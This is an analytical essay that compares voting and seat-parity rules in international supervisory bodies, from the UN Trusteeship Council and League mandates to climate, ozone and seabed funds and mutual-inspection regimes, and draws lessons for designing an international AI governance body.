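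The Assembly had more success when it asked for information. It requested a separate section on each territory's progress towards self-government or independence, and the Council instructed its drafting committees to write one. The Assembly's Fourth Committee also heard petitioners itself, so people the Council had turned away might still get a hearing. This pressure kept independence on the agenda every year, whether or not the administering states wanted to discuss it.

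### How the Council lost its parity

The Charter's formula depended on there being enough administering states. Permanent members of the Security Council kept their seats whether or not they administered a territory, so the other side could not shrink below the number of permanent members that administered none. If *a* states administered territories and *p* of them were permanent members, there were at least 5 − *p* members on the other side. Parity was possible only if

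*a* ≥ 5 − *p*.

In the late 1950s, seven states on the Council administered trust territories, and three of them were permanent members of the Security Council. The other two permanent members, China and the Soviet Union, held seats automatically, and the General Assembly elected five more states to match the seven. Equal division was possible only with at least three administering states, and if there were exactly three, at least two had to be permanent members.

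Each time a territory became independent, the Council moved closer to that limit. In 1959 Pakistan's representative warned the Assembly that without parity the body was "not a Trusteeship Council, but something else". In 1961 Tunisia's representative said that the Council's position was illegal and could impair the validity of its decisions. Some lawyers, however, regarded a temporary imbalance as harmless.

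Parity ended for good on 31 January 1968, when Nauru's trusteeship agreement was terminated. Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had shared responsibility for the island, although Australia alone governed it. New Zealand and the United Kingdom now had no trust territory to administer, which left only Australia and the United States as administering states, so *a* was 2 and *p* was 1. Four permanent members sat opposite them, joined by Liberia until its term ended that December. No further election could restore the balance. Some lawyers argued that Australia had always been Nauru's only administering state, in which case parity might already have been lost around 1962.

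The Soviet Union's position changed with its interests. In 1959 its delegate insisted that the Council could not operate with a membership that did not match the Charter. By late 1967, when the administering states were about to become the minority, another Soviet delegate opposed any talk of amending Article 86. He argued that the article was meant to keep the administering states from outnumbering the rest, and that this was no longer a danger.

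The administering states may have lost less influence than a count of seats would indicate. Two of the four permanent members now on the other side, France and the United Kingdom, had administered trust territories themselves and did not necessarily vote with that side. By the time the Council voted on sending a mission to Palau, the last trust territory, which the United States administered, the formal division between administering and other states was a poor guide to how members would vote. According to an account on the legal database vLex, France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted in favour, and one member voted against. The mission consisted of one Frenchman and one Briton.

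Palau became independent in 1994, and the Trusteeship Council suspended its operations on 1 November 1994. The United Nations' *Trusteeship Council* lists the five permanent members of the Security Council as the Council's current members, none of which has a trust territory to administer.

### How much credit the Council deserves

All eleven territories became self-governing or independent, some as new states and others by joining a neighbour. That was the trusteeship system's stated goal, so it is natural to count this outcome as a success for the Council. *The Composition of the Trusteeship Council* quotes a 1959 article by Bailey, who argued that parity led both sides to look for acceptable compromises, since neither could force a resolution through, and that the Council therefore took a technical approach instead of a political one.

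The target dates of 1956 fit this description, as do the many resolutions that passed after a tied vote removed a passage. But a compromise between two groups of governments may not be acceptable to the people they are discussing. Moderation in the Council also does not explain why an administering state would leave. Britain rejected the timetable in 1955 and opposed even the partial targets of 1956, so the search for agreement in New York probably did not persuade it to give up Tanganyika.

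The Council probably helped more by giving people in the territories a hearing. The 1954 mission listened to the Tanganyika African National Union and published a report that took its views seriously, neither of which depended on winning a vote in the Council. Lennox-Boyd's complaint about the attention the mission paid to the party is useful evidence, because he had no reason to exaggerate the party's importance. The administering states could delay or reshape a visit, but a tied Council vote could not undo what a mission had already reported.

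Even this apparent influence has other possible explanations, including the growth of nationalist movements and Britain's declining willingness to pay for an empire. Tanganyika became independent in December 1961, less than seven years after Lennox-Boyd had rejected a timetable. According to Learning on Screen's *Tanganyika Independence*, the commentary to a newsreel of that year, the date was settled at a constitutional conference in Dar es Salaam attended by the British governor, the nationalist leader Julius Nyerere and Iain Macleod, who was by then colonial secretary. Neighbouring Uganda and Kenya, British territories that the Council never supervised, became independent in 1962 and 1963. Supervision may have brought Tanganyika's independence forward by a year or two, but comparing three countries with different politics and settler populations cannot establish that.

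## Colonial supervision without equal seats

Besides the Trusteeship Council, three international bodies did much of the supervising of colonial rule in the twentieth century, and only one of them had equal seats. The League of Nations used a commission of experts. The United Nations had an evenly split committee for colonies outside the trusteeship system, then replaced it with one on which the colonial powers were a small minority. If equal seats held the Trusteeship Council back, the two bodies without them should have decided more and changed more.

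| Body | Active | Members | Share held by supervised states | Visits to territories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent Mandates Commission | 1921–1939 | Experts serving as individuals | None as governments; their nationals were a minority | None |
| Committee on Information from Non-Self-Governing Territories | 1947–1963 | Governments | Half | None |
| Trusteeship Council | 1947–1994 | Governments | Half, until 1968 at the latest | Regular, with consent |
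| Committee of 24 | 1961 to the present | Governments | Small minority | Only by invitation |

### The League's experts

The League set up the Permanent Mandates Commission in December 1920 to examine how countries such as Britain, France and Japan governed former German and Ottoman territories under League mandates. The Commission's constitution reserved a majority of its seats for nationals of countries without mandates. According to *Permanent Mandates Commission*, a newspaper report from the same month, the League's Council decided to choose members for personal merit and to exclude anyone whose post made them dependent on their government. Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI also serve as individuals.

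Members who were independent of their governments could still share those governments' outlook. Many came from imperial and foreign policy circles, and Lord Lugard, the British member for years, had been governor-general of Nigeria. Still, no government had the formal power to instruct him the way the US government instructed its delegate Sears in 1955.

Each mandatory power sent a yearly report and a representative to answer questions about it. The Permanent Mandates Commission (1924) examined the reports with the representatives present, then drew up its observations. It could not demand anything, so when it wanted to know that year what a conference had decided about the nationality of people in some of the mandated territories, it recommended that the Council request the British government "to be so good as to communicate to it, if possible" the information.

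The supervised states had their protection in the League's Council. Britain, France and Japan all held mandates and also had permanent Council seats, and most Council decisions needed unanimity. Because any one of them could block action in the Council, which sat above the Commission, they did not need half the Commission's seats.

The Commission also depended on the supervised states for much of what it knew, because it never visited a territory. Inhabitants with a complaint had to send it through the government they were complaining about. In May 1931, for example, Britain forwarded a memorandum from the Arab Executive Committee, a political body in Palestine, responding to a British policy statement of October 1930, and attached its own observations. The minutes of the Permanent Mandates Commission (1931) show the petition on the agenda on 20 June, along with the chairman's report on petitions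 he had rejected as not deserving attention.

In 1926 the Commission's members tried to get more, including the possibility of hearing some petitioners in person. The British and French foreign ministers, Austen Chamberlain and Aristide Briand, attacked the Commission for going too far. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported considerable resentment of this criticism among the smaller states. Fridtjof Nansen, the Norwegian explorer and delegate, argued that petitions acted as a safety valve and had improved relations between communities in Palestine. The agency also reported that a committee of the League's Assembly took the Commission's side and passed a resolution praising its "zeal and devotion". The states under supervision still won the dispute, even though outsiders held a majority on the Commission. The Council decided in 1927 to leave the procedure as it was, and the Commission never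 heard petitioners formally.

The Commission could, however, make its proceedings public. Its twenty-first session ended on 13 November 1931, and by 29 December the League had issued the Permanent Mandates Commission's *Minutes of the Twenty-First Session* (1931). The volume contained the discussions, the Commission's report and the mandatory powers' comments, so anyone could compare the members' questions with the governments' answers.

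Historian Susan Pedersen, whose book *The Guardians* is the leading study of the mandates system, mainly emphasizes the effects of publicity. In an interview with Shenk for *Booked*, she said that the Allies had expected publicity to show the world how well they governed, but that "publicity cuts two ways". When people in South West Africa, Syria and Western Samoa rose up against their new rulers in the 1920s, the League had to investigate, and its investigations spread their grievances around the world. The system was meant to stabilize the imperial order but became a way to challenge it. According to a review of the book in the journal *Humanity*, Pedersen argues that the Commission transformed that order through oversight and international "talk", rather than by making imperial rule more humane.

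That is a large effect for a body with no enforcement power, and it is hard to separate from the effect of the uprisings, which would have made news without the Commission. It was also little comfort to people living under a mandate at the time. But if Pedersen is even partly right, the effect came from questions, answers and a printed record, which the Commission could have produced however its members voted.

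### An evenly split committee for the other colonies

Most colonies never came under the UN trusteeship system. For these colonies, Article 73(e) of the Charter required the governing state only to send the Secretary-General technical information on economic, social and educational conditions. In 1947 a committee of sixteen states began to examine this information. Eight of its members were states that sent such information, and the other eight did not. The committee later became the Committee on Information from Non-Self-Governing Territories.

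The equal division had an early success. In the autumn of 1947 the Assembly's Fourth Committee, where every UN member had a vote, changed the resolutions that the sixteen had proposed. The full Assembly then restored and adopted all the original texts. Sir Carl Berendsen of New Zealand, which governed several Pacific islands, had urged it to do so, defending the texts as reasonable compromises between the two groups. This is about as clear an example as the record offers of a larger body preferring a balanced committee's text to the majority's own version. The first of the resolutions, however, only invited states to use a standard form when sending in their information.

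Under its terms of reference, the committee could address only general subjects such as education and could not make recommendations about particular territories. All its members were governments. In 1952 the UN General Assembly recognized that direct participation by the territories could help the committee's work, but the inhabitants did not get their own votes.

By the early 1960s some delegations were frustrated with the committee. A United Nations record of May 1963 contains the accusation that it had made itself the spokesman of the administering powers instead of furthering self-determination. Ecuador's delegate disagreed, describing the committee as a functional body that had helped many territories to independence. He added that the Assembly had since asked it to examine political and constitutional information too. It is hard to give the committee that much credit when it could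 not make recommendations about individual territories, although its studies may well have been useful to people building schools and health services.

The UN General Assembly (1963) closed the committee on 16 December of that year and passed its work to the Committee of 24. Parity had lasted only as long as the majority wanted it, because the committee was created by one Assembly resolution and could be ended by another. The Trusteeship Council's equal division was written into the Charter, which is very hard to amend. States that rely on equal seats for protection therefore have to ask who has the power to change how seats are divided.

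### The Committee of 24

In December 1960 the Assembly declared that all peoples had a right to self-determination and called for a speedy end to colonialism. The following November it created a special committee to examine how states were applying the declaration. According to *Committee of 24*, a British government paper of 1974, the president of the Assembly appointed seventeen members from different parts of the world, and the number rose to 24 in 1962. The committee covered every colony and took over from earlier committees on Angola, the other Portuguese territories and South West Africa.

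In 1962 three of the committee's 24 members, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, governed territories of the kind it examined. If everyone voted, a proposal needed thirteen votes, so the other 21 members could pass one even if eight of them voted against it. On the Trusteeship Council, it had been worth negotiating for months to win a single American vote. On this committee that vote made almost no difference, so the majority had little reason to soften a text to win it. The committee usually worked by consensus, but a minority has little bargaining power when everyone knows how a vote would go.

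It also relied less on the supervised states for information, so a government could no longer keep a territory out of discussion by saying nothing about it. The United Nations' *Declaration on Independence for Colonial Countries and Peoples*, an account of its work in 1967, explains that its background information came from published sources as well as from what the governing states sent in.

Britain had abstained on both the resolution that created the committee and the one that enlarged it. It still took a seat, hoping to influence the other members, but made clear that it would accept no intervention in its territories. The committee repeatedly tested this position by asking to send visiting missions. In 1967 it wanted to visit Fiji, then a British colony, and the Assembly's Fourth Committee considered a resolution asking Britain to provide facilities. Britain refused, and its representative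 said that a visit would serve no useful purpose and that the leader of Fiji's majority party had publicly opposed one. The party leader's opposition was a serious argument because he could claim to speak for some of the governed, though he could hardly speak for the Fijians who had voted against him.

Britain invited a UN mission only twice in these years, to Aden and to Gibraltar, both in 1967. British officials thought the Aden visit was a disaster. It coincided with or set off violent unrest, and the visitors then wrote a report highly critical of Britain. The Trusteeship Council's missions, by contrast, had visited territories regularly. Until it changed its policy in 1974, Britain gave the committee with the large majority less access than it had given the evenly split Council.

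South Africa went much further than Britain. It had governed South West Africa under a League mandate, and it refused to place the territory under trusteeship after the League dissolved. In 1953 the Assembly set up a committee to continue the supervision. South Africa sent it no reports, forwarded no petitions and didn't comment on those that arrived by other routes. This hampered the committee, but it also gave the committee a reason to ask to hear petitioners in person, which the League had never allowed. In 1956 the International Court of Justice advised that it could. South Africa had given up its chance to reply before anyone else spoke, but it kept the territory until 1990, when South West Africa became independent as Namibia.

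### Britain and the United States leave

Australia left the Committee of 24 in 1969 and Italy in 1970. Britain's final quarrel was over a programme of action that the Assembly adopted in October 1970. The idea had appeared in a UN document for a commemoration of the 1960 declaration, planned for the UN's twenty-fifth anniversary, when many heads of state would be in New York. The programme called the continuation of colonialism a crime that violated the Charter, and the Assembly meant it to guide the committee's future work.

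Britain gave notice on 11 January 1971 that it was leaving the UN's Committee of 24. A minister, Joseph Godber, told Parliament that the programme was "thoroughly unrealistic" and that the government doubted whether the committee could help with the remaining problems (Hansard, *United Nations Committee of 24*). The question he was answering was probably planted. Yost (1971), in *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations to the Department*, reported a British diplomat saying that his side would arrange a "stimulated question" for the next day. The United States left the same year. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the American documents attributes that decision to frustration with the committee's increasingly radical tone.

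Both governments gave up little by leaving the committee, which could only make recommendations. Neither left the UN or stopped meeting its Charter duties. Godber said Britain would continue to observe the Charter's provisions on its territories. A British diplomat also told the Americans privately that Britain might join discussions of those territories if invited, though the diplomat thought it should not.

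Leaving the committee still had disadvantages, which British officials set out three years later when a new Labour government considered going back. The options paper, *Committee of 24*, explains that a member could speak on every item, lobby on drafts from inside and perhaps "damp down" some resolutions. The Assembly's own debates drew largely on the committee's work, so the states that walked out had left the first draft to their critics. But if Britain returned, it would be attacked more directly over southern Africa, without the Americans there to share the blame.

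The officials advised ministers against full membership. According to *UK Policy Towards the Committee of 24* (1974), the committee's chairman and its friendlier members had given the same advice. The chairman was Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania, whose mainland the Trusteeship Council had once supervised. The officials recommended moving from non-cooperation to greater cooperation, including giving the committee information about British territories. McLaren (1974), in *UK Policy Towards UN Committee of 24*, recorded on 31 May that ministers had agreed and that Britain's mission in New York could begin informal talks with Salim.

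### Obedience and norms

One premise of the case against parity was that a body without it would reach decisions and the supervised states would obey them. The Committee of 24 could pass whatever the majority wanted, year after year, but the supervised states had a poor record of obeying. Britain turned away most of the committee's missions before 1974, South Africa ignored the UN altogether, and the two most powerful supervised states on the committee gave up their seats.

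A defender of the committee could argue, with some reason, that obedience is the wrong test because the resolutions changed what governments felt they had to justify. The Charter had asked only for economic, social and educational information. By 1972, according to the United Nations, Australia, France, New Zealand, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States regularly included political and constitutional information as well. The United States also gave further details when the committee discussed US territories, even though it had resigned from the committee. Britain's arguments for cooperating in 1974 were about reputation. *UK Policy Towards the Committee of 24* records that Ivor Richard, Britain's ambassador to the UN, noted a wide expectation that the new government would work with the committee. He also thought that Britain could influence the committee's work on smaller territories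 and that cooperating would put no British interest in danger, which suggests that it required little of Britain.

It is hard to tell which of the committee's results came from its design. Its lopsided membership was itself a result of decolonization. Dozens of former colonies had joined the UN since 1945, and the majority they formed in the Assembly created the committee, so anti-colonial norms were already strong when it first met. The committee also inherited the harder cases. Much of Africa was independent by 1962, and Portugal, South Africa and the white minority government in Rhodesia would probably have defied an evenly split body just as readily. The League's Commission worked at a time when few governments questioned empire at all. No two of these bodies supervised similar territories under similar politics, so their records are not enough to measure how much equal seats helped or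 hurt.

The League and UN cases show that supervised states without half of the seats looked for protection elsewhere. They relied on the Council under the League, but at the UN they refused to cooperate with supervision and then withdrew from it. An international AI body that could outvote the host states of frontier developers would face the same problem, unless leaving meant losing something those states wanted to keep.

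Outvoting the supervised states did not give control to the people they governed either. In 1972 the People's Republic of China, which had recently taken over China's UN seat, asked the committee to remove Hong Kong from the list of colonies, arguing that it was Chinese territory under British occupation. The committee recommended removal and the Assembly agreed. The United Nations noted that Britain stopped reporting on Hong Kong that December. In this case a supervised state did comply, which ended UN scrutiny of a colony of about four million people who had no vote on the matter. The committee still meets, now with 29 members and a list of 17 territories, ten of them British. One of the ten is the Falkland Islands, although its voters chose overwhelmingly in 2013 to remain a British territory.

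## Majorities required on both sides: ozone, climate and seabed bodies

The Trusteeship Council decided by simple majority, so one defector from either half could settle a vote. Two environmental funds also divide their seats equally between two groups of states, but they require much wider agreement. The Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has approved more than 10,000 projects. The Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects that cut emissions or help countries cope with a changing climate, approved none at its July 2018 board meeting. The difference between the two funds suggests that equal seats do not cause deadlock by themselves.

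Developed countries provide the money and want to know how developing countries spend it, while developing countries want to know whether the money will arrive, so the relationship isn't quite one of supervisor and supervised. The funds are therefore a poor test of whether an even split protects the governed, though they are a good test of whether it stalls decisions.

### Seven seats each at the ozone fund

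The Montreal Protocol, in force since 1989, set a timetable for countries to give up ozone-depleting substances, and the Multilateral Fund covers the extra costs for developing countries. According to MOPAN (2019), a network of donor governments that assesses international organizations, the parties together decide every three years how much money the fund will have, and an Executive Committee approves the projects.

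A developing country can get help only if its annual use of CFCs and halons, two families of ozone-depleting chemicals, was below 0.3 kilograms per person. Because this can be measured, it leaves much less to argue about than deciding which side a country like Australia would be on in an AI treaty.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Rules of procedure for meetings of the Executive Committee* give each group seven seats and let it choose its own members. The committee decides by consensus whenever it can. If all efforts fail, a decision needs two thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority of each group. The parties wrote these rules for an interim fund, and the committee's later terms of reference have the same voting rule.

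If all fourteen members vote, a proposal needs ten votes, with at least four from each side. Four governments from one side can therefore block it, as can any five members of the committee, but three from the same side cannot if everyone else votes yes. The two sides also take turns in the chair. The Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee* credits the double majority with keeping either donors or recipients from dominating the fund.

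According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, the committee had approved 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries by June 2026, and 86% of them were complete. It approved about $4.49 billion between 1991 and 2025. Approvals have not slowed since, and the Fund's year-end summary, *2025* (2025), counted 286 new projects worth $138.2 million. The Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) reported that the committee approved another 149 projects and activities, worth $111.3 million, at a single meeting in mid-2026.

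These totals combine decisions made by consensus with decisions made by vote, so they do not show how often the committee has needed its fallback rule. They do show that a body with equal seats and a veto for each side can still reach decisions.

The number of projects a committee approves does not measure their quality. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 98th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) reports that 69 of the 84 national plans the committee had approved for phasing down HFCs, refrigerants that warm the climate, set a 2029 target above the country's average consumption in 2020–2022. The agency is a campaign group, and the treaty allows such targets because each country's baseline includes an allowance for older refrigerants. Still, a committee that needs both donors and recipients to agree has little reason to ask recipients for more than the treaty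 requires.

### A veto for each member of the climate fund

The Green Climate Fund's board has 24 members, twelve from developed countries and twelve from developing ones. The fund's founding document, adopted in 2011, required decisions by consensus and told the board to work out a procedure for when consensus failed. *Intense discussions at GCF Board prior to adoption of decision on voting* (Bose, 2019) notes that the board tried but could not agree on one. The wider UN climate talks also work by consensus, because Saudi Arabia blocked the voting rules that negotiators first proposed.

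Every board member therefore had a veto, and some used it. In 2017 Britain refused to back grants for rural development in Argentina and Paraguay, according to Climate Home News' *UN fund removes veto power over climate projects*. In October 2018 the American member blocked a Chinese bid for a green development loan, although the United States had gone back on $2 billion of its promised contribution. The board also repeatedly postponed policy decisions for lack of consensus, as *Developing world split on climate finance at UN flagship fund* (2019) reported.

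The worst meeting was in July 2018. Devex's *Q&A* with Zaheer Fakir of the fund recounted that the board failed to approve almost $1 billion in proposed projects and that the executive director unexpectedly resigned at the same meeting. This does not prove that the deadlock caused the resignation. Fakir also discussed gaps in the fund's policies, which would probably slow a board that decides by consensus. Without an agreed policy on when to give loans or grants, for example, members can reopen the question with every project.

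None of the vetoes of 2017 and 2018 depended on an equal split of seats. If developed countries had held only three of the 24 seats, the American member could still have stopped the Chinese loan.

The board's 24 governments were slow to reach consensus and sometimes failed badly, but by July 2019 the board had built up a portfolio of 111 projects worth $5.23 billion, according to DevelopmentAid's *Green Climate Fund Board approves USD 267 million for climate action*.

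### The voting rule of July 2019

Early in 2019 the developing countries were divided over whether to give up their vetoes. Board members who represented vulnerable communities joined rich countries in asking for decisions by vote, so that money would flow faster. The emerging economies resisted, although they also had something to gain, since China had just lost a project to a single objection. The Fiji Times' *UN fund removes veto power over climate projects*, a reprint of the Climate Home News article, named Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Iran as the last to hold out, because they feared that voting could put the developing world at a disadvantage.

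The board adopted a procedure at 3 a.m. on 9 July 2019, well after its meeting in Songdo, South Korea, was due to end. According to unnamed sources cited in *Green Fund Board agrees on procedure for decision-making* (Bose, 2019), developed countries had made its adoption a condition for putting new money into the fund. If so, the ability to withhold contributions gave developed countries bargaining power that equal seats did not offset.

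The Green Climate Fund's *Report of the twenty-third meeting of the Board* (2019) sets out the voting rule. A decision passes if at least four fifths of the members present and voting are in favour, unless four or more developed-country members or four or more developing-country members vote against it. Negotiators had first proposed a threshold of two thirds.

If all 24 members vote, a proposal needs 20 votes to reach four fifths, so five votes against always defeat it. The clause about the two sides therefore changes the result only when exactly four members vote against a proposal and all four come from the same side.

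| | Multilateral Fund | Green Climate Fund before July 2019 | Green Climate Fund since July 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats for each side | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Votes needed if everyone votes | 10 of 14 | No objection from anyone | 20 of 24 |
| Members of one side who can block | 4 of 7 | 1 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Members from any side who can block | 5 of 14 | 1 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

Blocking a decision is much easier in the climate fund than in the ozone fund, because it takes only a third of the members on one side rather than more than half. But the American member who stopped the Chinese loan in 2018 would now need the support of three other developed-country members. A small island state would also need allies to stop a project, so individual governments lost their protection under the reform, although the two groups kept theirs.

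The Green Climate Fund's board may vote only as a last resort, as confirmed by the board decision in the fund's *Report on the activities of the Co-Chairs* (2019). The board's two co-chairs must first agree that all efforts at consensus have failed. If a member objects to that finding, the board votes on the objection first, and the co-chairs need a four-fifths majority to prevail.

Several of the most divisive questions stay outside the procedure, and one member can still block them. They include:

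- moving the headquarters;
- any policy that would shut particular developing countries out of the fund's grants or loans;
- any contributions policy that would let donors restrict their money to certain regions or sectors;
- changes to the voting procedure itself.

For senior appointments, the Green Climate Fund's board holds secret ballots until one option has two thirds of the votes, and then has to confirm the result by consensus. The ballots were meant to prevent vetoes, but a single member could still block the result at the last step. The board noticed the problem in July 2019 and asked for a proposal by its next meeting, the twenty-fourth. It settled the matter eight meetings later than planned, at its thirty-second, in *B.32/10*, which sets out what happens if a member will not accept the result.

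It is hard to judge how much the rule has sped up other decisions. The board approved ten projects in July 2019, but it did so at the same meeting where it adopted the rule, too soon for the rule to explain the approvals. The board's compendium of decisions must show the tally for every decision adopted by vote, so anyone can count them. But a low count could mean either that the rule isn't helping, because members avoid votes under such a cumbersome procedure, or that it is helping, because a lone objector gives way early when everyone can see how a vote would end.

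### Why one fund decides more easily

The two funds divide their seats the same way, so something else must account for the difference between them. The voting rule is an obvious candidate, because the ozone committee had a fallback vote from the start and the climate board went without one for years. Single governments blocked projects in 2017 and 2018 that a vote could have rescued, which is direct evidence that the rule mattered. The evidence is weaker for the July 2018 meeting, because a board that cannot agree on its policies might also fail to find 20 votes for them.

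The ozone fund also has an agreed technical aim. MOPAN noted that the fund differs from most organizations it assesses in that it serves one treaty, concentrates on phasing out specific substances, and is small. The treaty's schedule sets which substances each country must reduce and by when. A committee member who wants to reject a project has to explain how the country will otherwise meet its target. Both sides lose if nothing passes, since the recipient falls out of compliance and the donor gets less ozone protection than it wanted.

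Members of the climate board disagreed about more basic things. In July 2019 they debated a $20 million programme for women farmers in Ghana, most of it in loans. Members from Saudi Arabia, Tanzania and Liberia asked why a fund meant to help vulnerable people was lending to them at all. At the same meeting, Iran's member wanted assurances that sanctions imposed by individual countries would not cut anyone off from the fund. The board agreed on wording for both arguments, which Bose reported, but neither had much to do with whether a project would work.

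Large sums alone evidently do not stop the ozone committee from agreeing. The ozone fund's projects have cost a little over $400,000 each on average, compared with about $47 million in the climate fund's portfolio in July 2019, and members have more reason to fight over the larger amount. Yet in 2026 the ozone committee approved a project of almost $22 million for Thailand and another of just over $22 million for Colombia, Ghana and Jordan, both close to the average of about $27 million for the ten projects that the climate board approved in July 2019.

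The climate board's agenda was also much heavier. Its July 2019 meeting had 27 items, ranging from individual projects to money laundering, gender policy and the next round of fundraising. Even at that productive meeting, the board put off a new framework for deciding which organizations may receive its money. The ozone committee can leave its most contentious question, the size of the fund, to others. IISD reported that a technical panel estimates how much the fund will need for 2027–2029, and that all parties to the protocol were due to negotiate the amount in November 2026. A shorter agenda probably helps, but the ozone committee has never had a long one for comparison.

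Rivalry between members explains less than one might expect. According to the Multilateral Fund, China and the United States both sat on the ozone committee in 2025, when it granted 286 approvals. The two governments had clashed on the climate board over the loan.

Only two funds can be compared, and they differ in all of these respects, so the comparison cannot show how much each explanation contributes. The evidence is strongest for the single-member veto and the lack of a shared technical aim. Founders of an AI council could avoid the veto by adopting the ozone committee's voting rule. Copying its aim would be harder, because governments have no agreed list of dangerous AI capabilities with a date for each. Without such a list, a council would probably argue the way the climate board did.

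### Four chambers at the International Seabed Authority

Both funds need a majority to act, whereas the International Seabed Authority needs one to refuse. The Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, an area the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the common heritage of humankind. Companies want the nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese there. Almost every state belongs to the Authority, but the United States does not.

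An elected Council of 36 states makes most decisions. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) describes the five groups that Council members come from: large consumers of the minerals, the biggest investors in seabed mining, large exporters from mines on land, developing states with special interests, and states chosen to balance the world's regions. The consumers, investors and exporters have four seats each.

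Developed countries disliked the original arrangements, and a later treaty changed them. Under the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (Centre for International Law, 1994, unofficial text), the consumers, the investors and the exporters each form a separate voting chamber, and the developing states from the two remaining groups form a fourth. If consensus fails, an ordinary decision of substance needs two thirds of the Council, and a majority in any one chamber can block it. Three investor states can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support.

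### How a deadlock approves a mine

For a mining plan the rule works the other way round. The 1994 Agreement takes an application through these steps:

1. A company or public body applies, with a state as its sponsor, and submits an assessment of the likely damage to the environment.
2. The Legal and Technical Commission, whose 41 members the Council elects, examines the application and makes a recommendation.
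3. If the Commission recommends approval, the Council normally has 60 days to act. To refuse, it needs two thirds of the members present and voting, and also a majority in each of the four chambers.
4. If the vote to refuse falls short, the Council has to approve the plan. If the Council does not decide in time, the plan counts as approved.

Suppose all 36 members vote on a plan that the Commission has recommended, and 34 vote to refuse it, with only two investor states in favor. The plan goes ahead, because the four-member investors' chamber is split evenly and so has no majority for refusal. Any 13 Council members, even if spread across the chambers, can also save a plan that the other 23 want to refuse.

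If the Commission recommends refusal or makes no recommendation, the Council may still approve the plan, but only under its ordinary rules. In the text published by the ChanRobles Virtual Law Library, these require two thirds in favour and no chamber with a majority against, so in this case a deadlock defeats the applicant. So much depends on the Commission that both supporters and opponents of mining have good reason to care who sits on it.

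An even split within a chamber helps the applicant whether or not the Commission recommended the plan. If a chamber splits two to two, the two votes against are too few to refuse a recommended plan or to count as opposition to one that the Commission did not recommend.

The Council has often simply followed the Commission on plans to explore the seabed rather than mine it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that in July 2026 the Council approved extensions of exploration contracts on the Commission's recommendation. The founders had routine approvals like these in mind when they made refusal so difficult. A company that has spent years and millions of dollars on surveys wants to know that a hostile majority cannot take away its claim.

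The chambers may not protect applicants as reliably as their design suggests. The members elected France, Germany and South Korea to the investors' group for terms that begin in 2027, but France and Germany were among the states that emphasized in July 2026 how much scientific groundwork must come before any mining. If both voted to refuse a plan, the applicant would need the support of the other two investors. People who might bear the damage have no chamber. Vanuatu has raised the possible effects on tuna fisheries, and islanders who live from tuna depend on governments like Vanuatu's to keep raising them.

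Anyone who gives an AI regulator a fixed period to review a model, such as 30 days, faces the same choice about what happens if the period ends without a decision. An AI treaty could also reverse the Authority's procedure, so that a recommendation by independent evaluators to hold a model back would stand unless a majority of host states and a majority of other states rejected it.

### A mining code still unfinished in 2026

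No company can count on these rules yet, because the Authority has not finished its mining code, the detailed regulations for commercial mining. The law of the sea convention requires the Council to adopt such regulations by consensus, so a single member can delay the whole code, including its environmental safeguards. Rejecting a recommended mine, by contrast, takes at least 24 votes if every member votes.

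The 1994 Agreement includes a procedure in case the regulations stall. A state whose company intends to apply for approval of a mining plan can ask the Council to finish the regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the plan, based on the convention's general principles and any provisional rules. Nauru made such a request in 2021, and the two years ran out in 2023. States have argued ever since about whether the clause obliges the Council to approve a plan or only to consider it.

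Negotiations were unfinished when the Authority's annual session closed on 31 July 2026. In March the Council had discussed 29 of 32 outstanding issues, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *The Council of the International Seabed Authority Advances Negotiations*. In July delegates worked from the third version of a consolidated text. They made progress on test mining and on rules against monopolies but remained far apart on issues such as how to price environmental damage. By then 46 countries supported a moratorium or a precautionary pause.

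So far the stalemate has mostly suited the countries that want a pause. In July the African states were still discussing which standards should be in place before the first application for commercial mining. Many companies with exploration contracts have spent less than they planned, and they blame the missing regulations. But this could change quickly if a company applied and the Commission recommended its plan, because those countries would then need two thirds of the Council and all four chambers to refuse it.

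In March 2025 the American arm of The Metals Company announced that it would bypass the Authority by applying for a mining permit under United States law, and in April President Trump signed an executive order to speed up such permits. Most members of the Authority regard mining outside its control as illegal. The Authority began asking its contractors whether they were meeting their obligations, and two subsidiaries of The Metals Company brought a case against it at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to have the inquiry suspended. On 18 July 2026 the tribunal's judges told the Authority to explain the procedure behind the inquiry, and the case is still open.

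The United States told the July session that it had approved no applications so far. A veteran delegate admitted to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin that commercial mining without agreed international rules "can no longer be ruled out". The members have still kept a place for the United States. They elected Italy to the consumers' group for the term from 2027, but Italy is to give up its seat if the United States joins.

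## Rival states that inspect each other

On the Trusteeship Council, Haiti and India could examine how Belgium governed Ruanda-Urundi, but Belgium could not examine how Haiti and India were governed. Under reciprocal supervision, two states make the same promise and each inspects the other to check that the promise is kept. Each state is both supervisor and supervised, so parity means that they are equally open to inspection as well as having equal votes. A government that wants to enter a rival's sites at short notice has to open its own sites on the same terms.

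Mutual inspection should discourage extravagant demands, because each government must accept at home the same inspections it demands of the other. Each side can also respond to bad conduct without a vote, by withdrawing the access it grants. The threat of withdrawal may keep both sides honest, but a single suspected breach can also end the arrangement.

Equal votes alone do not determine whether inspections last. Korea had a commission with two members from each side after 1953, but its inspections ended within three years. Argentina and Brazil have had a commission with the same split since 1991, and its inspections continue.

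### A veto over the test-ban inspectors

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on banning nuclear tests in 1958. They expected to need inspectors, because a small underground explosion could look like an earthquake on distant instruments. They disagreed about which states should sit on the commission overseeing the inspectors. In 1961 the Soviet Union also demanded that the single administrator planned for the inspectorate be replaced by three, one each from the Western, Soviet and neutral camps, who would all have to agree.

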